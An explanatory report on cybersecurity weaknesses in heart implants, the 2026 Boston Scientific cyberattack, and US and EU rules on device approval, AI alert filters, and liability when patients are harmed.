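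The implants themselves took longer to fix. In August 2017, after Abbott had bought St. Jude, the FDA announced a software update for pacemakers implanted in about 465,000 patients. It required any device communicating with the pacemaker to prove that it was authorised. A similar update for defibrillators followed in April 2018, together with a feature that warns patients when the battery is draining too fast. Clinics could switch off the radio link in defibrillators that could not accept the update, but those patients would also lose remote monitoring.

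In October 2018, the FDA warned about programmers, the machines that clinics use with Medtronic's heart implants. The programmers could download software over the internet without checking that the connection was secure, so an intruder might have changed how they worked. Medtronic blocked them from its download network, and company representatives had to update them with a USB drive instead.

In March 2019, the FDA warned that the radio link between Medtronic's defibrillators, programmers and home monitors had no encryption to hide the content of messages and no authentication to check who sent them. Eleven years after the laboratory study, a nearby attacker could still have intercepted or altered messages to a defibrillator.

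Of the 18 security notices the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025, only these five warnings were about specific heart implants or their equipment. Despite its title, Menon's review deals mostly with weaknesses, not actual break-ins. Medtronic disclosed its 2025 weaknesses in its own bulletins, so the shortage of later FDA notices does not mean that implants became secure. None of the 18 notices is specifically about a brain or spinal stimulator, but this could mean that researchers have examined those devices less often.

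### Has an attack ever injured a patient?

No deliberate attack on an implant is known to have injured or killed a patient. Menon writes that the FDA had confirmed no reports of injuries or deaths linked to the weaknesses described in its notices. Medtronic had seen no malicious use of the weaknesses in its home monitors, and no attacks or harm related to those on its website.

This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because an attack could look like an ordinary malfunction. If a defibrillator fails to give a shock, the cause could be a fault, unsuitable settings or an attack. Clinics rarely examine implants after a death, and older devices may keep no record of who connected to them. The FDA now recommends that devices detect and record suspected intrusions.

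Attacks on individual implants are probably rare, because an attacker using the radio link needs specialist knowledge, has to get close to the victim, and can make little money from it. Companies are more profitable targets, and an attacker can breach one without knowing how an implant works. Arghire reports that the Boston Scientific data breach discovered in May 2026 resulted from "vishing", in which a caller tricks someone into giving access or information.

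Attacks on device makers can still affect patients. In March 2026, the device maker Stryker reported an attack that delayed surgeries and disrupted its manufacturing and shipping (Claims Journal, *Medtronic Says Cyberattack on IT Network Has Not Disrupted Operations*, 2026).

Security measures can also cause harm, as happened when a woman's Abbott defibrillator wrongly identified her home transmitter as an attacker and went into backup mode.

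### Why not simply lock the implant?

If a man with a defibrillator collapses while travelling abroad, the hospital may need to read his device's records or stop it from giving repeated, unnecessary shocks. The emergency team may be unable to help him in time if the defibrillator accepts commands only from his own clinic's programmer. But accepting commands from any programmer makes a stolen one a danger to every patient with that model.

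A magnet partly solves this problem because it can suspend shocks without a password, but it cannot change detailed settings or show doctors what happened. An attacker could also use a magnet, but would have to place it on the patient's chest and keep it there.

Makers can apply the same idea to programmers. The FDA describes giving a programmer extra powers only if it also sends a very short-range signal, which a home monitor farther away could not imitate. This protects against distant attackers while still letting an emergency team at the patient's side use those powers when the patient's own clinic is closed. It does not stop someone who steals a suitable programmer and approaches the patient.

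Security also uses battery power, because the implant has to do calculations to encrypt messages and check who sent them. Most heart implants have batteries that doctors can replace only by surgery. An attacker could drain the battery by repeatedly sending requests that the implant has to check and reject. Halperin and colleagues built a prototype that checked requests using energy from the incoming radio signal, so that rejecting a stranger's request would not use the implant's battery.

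Giving every implant of one model the same secret digital key would be convenient in an emergency, but anyone who extracted the key from one device could unlock them all. The FDA advises makers to design systems so that breaking into one device does not reveal the keys to others. It also advises against using serial numbers as keys, because patients may share them when asking about a recall.

### The risks of updating and of waiting

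A failed update can interrupt treatment for someone whose heart depends on a pacemaker. Before the 2017 pacemaker update, the FDA advised doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with patients, and to print or save the device's settings in case the update erased them.

The best figures come from the security update for Abbott's defibrillators. The table applies Qian and colleagues' rates for mistaken resets (one in 330) and failed updates (one in 25,000) to the roughly 83,000 devices that still lacked the update.

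| If all 83,000 defibrillators | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Stay without the update and reset | About 250 |
| Receive the update and become permanently stuck | 3 or 4 |

A clinic can usually restore a device that has reset, though the patient may have had unnecessary shocks by then. A stuck device is more serious because it has to be replaced. Still, the update looks worthwhile even without counting any protection against real attackers. For most other updates, the decision is harder because the chance of an attack is unknown. A failed update is also more dangerous for a patient who depends on pacing than for one whose pacemaker rarely acts.

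Patients can also go without an update because nobody installs it. Home transmitters update automatically, but only if they are plugged in and connected, and many patients never activate theirs. Updates to the implant itself may require an office visit, as Medtronic's software for detecting broken leads did. Patients who have replaced routine visits with remote checks may wait longer for one.

### The August 2026 attack on Boston Scientific

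On August 25, 2026, Boston Scientific discovered an attack that disrupted its manufacturing and stopped it from processing and shipping orders. Its statement the next day did not mention remote monitoring. Late on August 27, the company said that patients who already had remote monitoring could still transmit data and their clinics could still see it, but new patients could not join. Boston Scientific's *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) collects these statements.

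| Patient | During the disruption |
|---|---|
| Already monitored remotely | No known effect on the implant or monitoring |
| New pacemaker or defibrillator | Implant worked, but its home transmitter could not be activated |
| New insertable monitor | Monitor recorded episodes after activation at the clinic, but could not pair with the patient's phone |

A defibrillator implanted on August 27 would therefore still have delivered a shock for a dangerous rhythm, but the clinic would not have received an automatic alert. During a visit, clinics could still read new implants and upload an insertable monitor's recordings to the monitoring system.

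Boston Scientific restored new activations of remote monitoring on September 8, two weeks after discovering the attack, according to its *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026). Implants could then send the recordings they still held, but an insertable monitor with a nearly full memory might already have overwritten some of its recordings.

Remote monitoring was therefore partly affected, although the main evidence is the company's own account. The American Hospital Association (AHA) repeated that account and noted that the investigation was still open. Boston Scientific's updates do not give the number of patients waiting or describe what clinics did for them. Its detailed assurances covered only heart devices, although it also makes brain and spinal stimulators. For other products, it reported no known effect on devices not connected to its network.

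By August 29, the company had found no effect on its cloud-based systems and had traced the intrusion to certain computers on its own premises, which may explain why existing monitoring continued. But activating a new transmitter evidently depended on something the attack had disrupted, so keeping the main monitoring service separate did not protect that step.

The cyberattack may also have affected patients by delaying deliveries. Mahatole (2026) reports in *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* that by September 8 the company had resumed manufacturing at most of its sites but still had a backlog of orders. A hospital waiting for a particular replacement device might have had to postpone an operation or use another maker's model.

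An attack on the monitoring servers would have a wider effect. At the alert rates in the large 2019 US study, a clinic with 1,000 patients would receive about 120 alerts in two weeks, including about six urgent ones. If all the patients' devices came from the affected maker, none of those alerts would arrive on time. Defibrillators would still treat dangerous rhythms, and most implants would store at least some recordings to send later. The main harm would be delay, especially for patients whose leads or batteries were failing.

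To prepare for a monitoring outage, a clinic could keep its own list of patients by device maker, model and urgency, with current phone numbers. Staff could then call in patients who depend on pacing or have a suspect lead, and tell the rest that nobody is receiving their data. A clinic that kept the list only on the maker's website might be unable to see it during the outage.

### What the law requires of new devices

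Since March 29, 2023, US makers have had to meet specific security requirements when they apply to sell a "cyber device". *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, Section 524B of the main US law on drugs and devices, defines this as a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to security threats.

The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. Its guidance includes any device that communicates by Bluetooth or other radio, as well as implants that communicate with an older style of programmer through a magnetic link. Nearly every new implant that a clinic can check wirelessly should therefore count as able to connect to the internet.

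The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a weakness to the maker and the two agree on when to publish it. In the St. Jude case, by contrast, investors heard about the weaknesses before the company had fixed them.

The maker must also provide a list of the device's software components, including those from other companies. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, these lists show which devices contain it. The maker must release updates for known weaknesses that need fixing on a regular schedule that it can justify, or as soon as possible if the weaknesses are critical and could cause uncontrolled risks. The law doesn't set a number of days for either.

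In its more detailed advice, the FDA recommends strong authentication on the device itself, digitally signed updates, and protection against an attacker reinstalling an older, weaker version. It also recommends that makers plan for an update that stops halfway and state how well each part of the system works during a long loss of communication. This advice is not binding, and makers can use other methods if these meet the law's requirements.

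### Older implants still in patients

Section 524B applies when a maker submits an application, so it did not automatically impose new duties on models approved earlier. If the maker later applies to change such a model, the requirements apply to that application. Even when the change has nothing to do with security, the FDA expects a list of software components, a plan for handling weaknesses and a statement of whether any critical weaknesses remain. A model that is no longer sold may never need another application, although thousands of people may still have it.

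The FDA can still act on these older implants under its general powers over device safety, which the 2022 law left unchanged. In its guidance, the agency also asks makers to consider devices that are still in use but no longer sold, because different software versions can carry different risks. But an old implant may lack the memory or processing power for modern security, and neither can be added after surgery.

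In 2019, Medtronic recalled 11 older insulin pump models because it could not fix their security weaknesses. Patients could exchange these pumps without surgery because they wore them outside the body. Replacing an implant requires an operation, which risks infection and damage to the leads. Many patients may therefore be safer keeping a device with a known weakness until its battery runs down.

The FDA recommends that device makers announce in advance when security support will end and warn users that the risk will grow afterwards. A hospital can use that date to plan when to replace a computer, but a patient would need to know it before the operation, when a doctor may still be able to choose a model with longer support.

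## What must makers prove, and who is liable when a patient is harmed?

Before selling an implant, a US maker must show that it is secure. The other evidence required depends on the product's route to market, which also affects whether an injured patient can later sue the maker. In the European Union (EU), approval does not protect makers from these lawsuits, and a new liability law applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

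### Two US routes to market

Congress set up the present system in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield caused serious infections and several deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the highest-risk class, includes pacemakers and other devices that keep people alive or could seriously endanger their health.

Under premarket approval, the stricter route, the maker must give the FDA evidence that provides "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The agency weighs the likely benefits against the risks, so it can approve a dangerous device for people who have no better option. It also reviews the labelling and the manufacturing process.

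The easier route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the 1976 law. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same purpose, and any new technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

In the 1980s, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) application, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and approved 32 through premarket approval. The review times are old, and the agency now often asks for more test data in a 510(k) application, but most devices still go through 510(k), the easier route.

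Defibrillators, modern pacemakers, deep brain stimulators and the CardioMEMS pressure sensor need premarket approval. Insertable cardiac monitors are in Class II and need only 510(k) clearance, as do the AI filters that check their alerts. An implant and its software can need different types of FDA review. SignalHF, a program that helps clinicians watch for heart failure, can use data from defibrillators but has a 510(k) number in the FDA's records. The agency treats the program as less risky than the implant because it informs a clinician but delivers no treatment.

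### What the makers of AI filters had to show

The second version of Implicity's filter had to keep at least 92% of real events, even at the low end of the plausible range. Implicity based this target on the first version's results. On monitors that had no AI filter from their maker, the low end was 92.4%, so the software passed narrowly. Implicity did not have to run a prospective trial, according to the FDA's published clearance summary.

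Abbott tested its atrial fibrillation filter on recordings from 911 US patients. Innolitics' *Assert-IQ (DM5000)* (2025), a copy of Abbott's 510(k) summary, reports that the filter kept 97.3% of real episodes, compared with all of them in the smaller published study by Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues. Abbott also reports consistent results across sexes and age groups, which the published study did not cover, but the summary gives no figures.

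When Medtronic added AccuRhythm to its older Reveal LINQ monitor in 2023, it relied on bench tests, which involved no new patients. The FDA summary states that the software met the company's criteria but doesn't give its accuracy.

This evidence fits the 510(k) standard, which compares a new product with an earlier one, but it does not show how many patients have a stroke because a filter discards a real event.

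### Approving algorithm changes in advance

A maker can retrain a neural network as it collects more recordings, but a significant change normally needs another FDA review. To avoid repeated reviews, the maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to both routes. It recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

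The FDA's 2024 version of this guidance divides the testing part into managing data, retraining the network, measuring its performance and delivering the update. For example, a company might plan to retrain its filter each year with more recordings from patients whose heart signals are weak. It could promise to test each version on recordings the network has never seen, and to release a version only if it keeps at least 98% of real events in both women and men. Using the filter on defibrillator recordings would fall outside that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

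Not every maker has such a plan. FDA (2025) records none for Boston Scientific's LUX-Dx II+ monitor, which the agency cleared in September 2025. A maker that does have one can change its filter without a new public clearance. Clinics therefore need to know which version was running on a given date, especially if they later have to explain a missed event.

### Reports after a sale

Makers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker within ten working days, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors' offices do not have to make these reports.

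The government can prosecute a maker that hides a safety problem. In 2011, a US court ordered Guidant, a defibrillator maker that Boston Scientific had bought, to pay more than $296 million for withholding safety information from the FDA.

But reporting depends on someone noticing the problem. A patient knows at once when a defibrillator delivers 25 unnecessary shocks. If a filter hides a real episode and the patient has a stroke two months later, the clinic may have no reason to connect the stroke to the filter. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that filters are safe.

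### Why the route to market affects lawsuits

Injured patients usually sue a maker under state law, because the 1976 law gives them no right to sue for damages. But that law also bars states from imposing on a device any safety "requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal ones. Lawyers call this overriding of state law by federal law preemption. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether a patient's claim for damages counts as a state requirement.

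Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defective lead was the likely cause. The FDA had cleared the lead through its 510(k) process in 1982. In 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court let her lawsuit proceed. It reasoned that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety," so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. The FDA had also told Medtronic by letter that clearance was not official approval.

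In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor used a balloon catheter with premarket approval to open a blocked heart artery, although its label advised against using it in arteries like his. The doctor also inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled against him and his wife by 8 to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* Because the FDA had approved that design and label, a state jury could not require different ones.

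| Claim against the maker | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The design was unsafe | Barred | Usually allowed |
| The warnings were inadequate | Barred if the FDA approved them | Usually allowed |
| The maker broke an FDA rule that matches a duty under state law | Can go ahead | Can go ahead |
| The maker deceived the FDA | Barred | Barred |

The last row comes from *Buckman*, a 2001 Supreme Court case about bone screws, in which the Court left it to the FDA to police fraud against the agency. Together, these rulings leave patients with an approved device little room to sue. They must show that the maker broke a federal rule and base their claim on a duty that exists under state law. A claim that these rulings allow can still fail for lack of evidence, as some of Riegel's did, including one that Medtronic had manufactured the catheter carelessly.

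After Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads began to fracture, thousands of patients sued. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of many of their claims because the leads had premarket approval. Medtronic nevertheless agreed that year to pay $268 million to settle the lawsuits.

Courts disagree about whether patients can sue makers for failing to report injuries to the FDA, so the outcome can depend on the state. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim from an Arizona man who became paralysed after complications with an implanted pain pump. In 2018, the Arizona Supreme Court rejected that view, finding that state law imposed no duty to report to the FDA.

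### Arguments for and against preemption

In the *Riegel* majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the FDA can compare the lives a device saves with the lives it endangers, while a jury sees only the person the device injured, because "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court." He thought it implausible that Congress would give one jury more power over a device's design than a state's own regulators have.

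Setting a defibrillator to wait longer before treating prevents many unnecessary treatments but can occasionally delay a shock that someone needs. A jury that heard only about the delayed shock might conclude that every defibrillator should act sooner, which could harm many more people.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after a series of device failures. Congress had created no federal compensation to replace state lawsuits, and nothing in the debates suggested that it meant to end them. Patients could still sue drug makers, whose products faced at least as strict a review. Ginsburg also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a device's problems. Under her reading, makers could still use FDA approval as evidence that they had been careful.

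Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result because of the law's wording, but saw no evidence that Congress had made the trade-off Scalia described. The FDA had once held that its approvals and state lawsuits usually work independently, but it supported Medtronic in *Riegel*.

Ginsburg's argument is especially relevant to software, because rare errors may appear only after thousands of people have used it. In a footnote to her dissent, she noted that *Riegel* did not decide what happens when evidence of a defect emerges after approval. The case also came long before the FDA began accepting plans for future algorithm changes. If a maker retrains an approved algorithm under such a plan and the new version harms someone, it is uncertain whether the FDA's acceptance of the plan also protects the maker from liability for that version.

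### Must a clinician read every alert, and how fast?

Preemption protects makers but not clinicians. In the United States, a clinician is negligent if they harm a patient by failing to act as a reasonably careful colleague would. A clinic that enrols someone in remote monitoring and agrees to receive their data has therefore probably taken on a duty to review it, much as a doctor who orders a blood test must check the result.

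Courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish what a careful clinician would do, and those experts can cite the 2023 consensus. In *New Consensus Statement on the Management of Remote Device Clinics*, Collins (2023) calls the consensus "a new standard of care", but Collins works for a monitoring company that could gain business if clinics felt obliged to do more. A clinic could still defend a different approach, because the consensus is not law and its one-day target for urgent alerts is based on expert opinion.

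| Red alert sent at 11 p.m. on Friday | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| Staff read it on Monday and phone the patient | Consistent with the consensus |
| Staff read it on Monday but phone the patient ten days later | Hard to defend, because reading an alert is not enough |
| Nobody reads it until Thursday because a nurse is on leave | Hard to defend, because clinics should plan for absences |
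| The clinic had switched that alert off | Depends on whether it had a sound medical reason and recorded it |

Under the consensus, clinics need not respond at night or at weekends, but a clinic could weaken its legal position by promising more than it delivers, for example in a leaflet telling patients that someone is always watching. The clinic could avoid this by giving patients its working hours in writing.

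Clinics have duties even when no alert arrives. Collins reports that they should make "every reasonable effort" to restore a lost connection. If a patient's transmitter has sent no data for three months and nobody has called the patient, the clinic can't simply argue that it received no warning.

Using an outside service adds another party that a patient could sue. If its technician wrongly dismisses a real episode, the service may be negligent, and the clinic may be too if it chose the service carelessly or never checked its work. Their contract can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it normally can't take away the patient's right to sue. According to Collins, the consensus also advises that device makers' representatives should not collect or prioritise data for clinic staff. If a representative does this informally and an alert is missed, it is unclear who was responsible.

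Malpractice claims often end in private settlements, so published rulings are a poor guide to how often clinics pay for missed alerts. The law is especially uncertain where software has hidden an alert, because the usual test is whether the clinician responded reasonably to what they saw, and in these cases they never saw the alert.

### EU approval and the AI Act

In the EU, a maker needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks higher-risk devices under the Medical Device Regulation. Implants with a power source, such as pacemakers and insertable monitors, are in the highest class, Class III, although the FDA puts insertable monitors in its middle class. Their makers usually need clinical studies unless they can justify relying on existing evidence. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or their health has unexpectedly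 and seriously worsened.

The regulation classifies separate software according to the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment is normally Class IIa, but is Class III if its errors could cause death or permanent damage. A missed episode of atrial fibrillation can be followed by a disabling stroke, so a strict reading of this rule could put an AI filter in a higher class than it has in the United States.

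The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including managing training data carefully, keeping automatic logs and allowing human oversight. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI medical devices remain subject to these duties after this year's changes to the Act. The duties cover devices that need a notified body's approval, but probably not those that only follow fixed rules written by people, because the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs.

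The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The Act's original date was August 2027. AI systems on sale before the new date will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

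Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that lawmakers moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes most of these duties directly. Medical devices remain in that part. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, objected that it had wanted a single set of rules under the device regulation. Two overlapping sets can mean duplicate paperwork, but the AI Act's requirements for logs and training data could help investigators find out why a filter hid an alert.

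Like the FDA, the EU can approve some changes in advance. Under the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment if the maker described the change in the original assessment. The maker must still follow the device regulation's rules on changes.

### The EU's new liability law

EU approval has never prevented patients from suing. German health insurers wanted Boston Scientific to pay for replacing Guidant pacemakers and defibrillators that belonged to groups with a known risk of failure. In 2015, the EU's top court ruled that every device in such a group could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in that particular one. The maker could also be liable for the cost of necessary replacement surgery.

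That ruling applied a 1985 law, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces. The directive originally covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026", and some guides, including Product Law Perspective (2026), still give that wording. An official correction in May 2026 extended it to products marketed on 9 December itself. Products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 law, although a later update that substantially changes one could bring it under the new rules.

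Makers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless, as they were under the 1985 law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive changes several things that matter for implants:

- **Software.** Software counts as a product, whether a company sells it alone or as part of a device. A digital service also counts as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it, which probably includes a monitoring network.
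- **Updates.** A maker that controls a product's software can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to provide one that safety requires.
- **Evidence.** A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can still try to disprove it.
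- **Psychological harm.** Patients can claim for medically recognised psychological damage, which could include trauma after repeated unnecessary shocks.

One defence makers still have is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, though member states may remove this defence for some products. A better product on the market is not enough to make an older one defective. Patients have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Some implants stay in the body for more than ten years, but the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

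National law, not the directive, still governs careless treatment by a doctor. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on claims for harm caused by AI.

### A hidden alert and a stroke

Suppose the man with the ten-minute episode of atrial fibrillation has an insertable monitor, and his clinic uses an AI filter from an independent software firm. The monitor detects the episode and sends the recording on Saturday morning. The filter wrongly classifies it as normal, and it does not appear on the clinic's screen. He does not start medicine to prevent clots. Three months later he has another stroke, and a doctor finds the old recording. All the products reached the market in 2027.

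He must first show that the hidden alert caused his stroke. In most US states, that means showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented it, a chance of more than 50%. His chance falls short, going by the 37% reduction in ARTESiA. About 37 of every 100 similar people who had a stroke without apixaban would have avoided it by taking the drug. His lawyers might argue that the drug works better in people who have already had a stroke. Some states also award damages for a lost chance of a better outcome.

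The patient has little basis for a claim against the monitor's maker in the United States, because the monitor worked. If the filter had been the maker's own, he could sue over its design, because both products had only 510(k) clearance. He could cite Biotronik's filter, which lets staff view rejected recordings, as evidence that a safer design was possible. In the EU, the maker would be liable for a defective filter if it supplied the filter or authorised its connection to the monitor. A court might have to decide whether letting an outside firm collect data from the maker's servers counts as authorisation.

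In the United States, he could sue the **software firm** for negligence. A strict liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, is less certain because courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product. The firm would point out that every filter makes some errors and that it had published its error rate. It might also find a cardiologist who agreed with the software, since expert reviewers sometimes disagree about such recordings.

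The firm could also cite its label in its defence. The FDA cleared Implicity's filter for use "on an advisory basis only", alongside a clinician's judgement. Implicity's software returns its classification to the monitoring platform with the original recording, so a clinician may be able to check it. An advisory label would be a weak defence for a filter like Abbott's, which gives the clinician nothing to judge.

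In the EU, he would not have to prove that the firm was careless, but one error would not automatically make the filter defective. The court would consider what safety patients could expect, including whether the product was meant to prevent harm and failed to. It could order the firm to disclose its test results. If he proved a defect, and strokes are a typical result of that defect, the court would presume that the defect caused his stroke. The firm could use the 37% figure to challenge that presumption, but the burden would be on the firm, whereas in the United States he must overcome that figure himself.

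The one-day target does not help the patient's case against the clinic, because no alert reached the staff. To hold the clinic liable, he would have to show that it chose, set up or checked the filter carelessly. The consensus advises accepting more false alarms for patients with an unexplained stroke, so he could ask why the clinic hid rejected episodes for people like him. The clinic would have a better defence if it had reviewed a sample of those episodes. EU countries apply their own rules on clinics' liability. French public hospitals, for example, have been liable for defective equipment even when they were not at fault. If the clinic and the software firm were both responsible, the clinic's mistake would not reduce what the firm owed him, though the firm might recover some of the money from the clinic.

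A doctor who never saw the recording and did not choose the filter has a strong defence in both systems. That defence is weaker if the doctor could see rejected episodes and had agreed to review them, or if the patient had reported palpitations and nobody looked at his full record.

All of this depends on someone finding the recording. If the platform deletes rejected episodes, or the patient's doctors assume that his monitor detected nothing, he may never learn that he has a claim.

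### If an automatic medication instruction causes harm

The second case involves the woman whose family doctor doubles her diuretic the day before an automatic plan tells her to take even more. Suppose she has a CardioMEMS sensor with a feature like Abbott's Dynamic Treatment Plan, her heart doctor chose the instruction months ago, and her family doctor did not tell the heart clinic about the new dose. She follows the instruction and damages her kidneys.

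The cause is easier to prove than in the stroke case, because the system records the instruction and blood tests can show how her kidneys changed afterwards. But in the United States, the maker is better protected, because CardioMEMS has premarket approval. She might argue that the app should have asked about recent changes to her medicines, but *Riegel* would probably bar that claim if the FDA had approved the app without such a question. She could still sue if the software had departed from its approved design, for example by telling her to take three tablets when her plan allowed one.

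Her doctors would have no such protection. She could ask why the heart doctor's plan did not limit repeated doses or include a blood test, and why the family doctor did not tell the clinic about the new dose. It would be hard to blame her for following her own clinic's instructions. But if the app had asked whether her medicines had changed and she had wrongly answered no, a court might reduce her compensation.

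Under the new EU directive, the maker of such a system could be liable alongside the doctors. The court would consider how people could be expected to use the product, and a change of dose by another doctor is easy to foresee. A mistake in the heart doctor's plan would not reduce what the maker owed the patient.

The US rules therefore give a maker more protection for software that tells a patient to change her medicine than for software that sorts recordings for a nurse. Scalia's reasoning would justify this because the first product goes through a stricter review. But that review happens before the software has been used in most of the situations where it could go wrong, and a patient harmed later may find that her main claim is against the doctor who wrote the plan.
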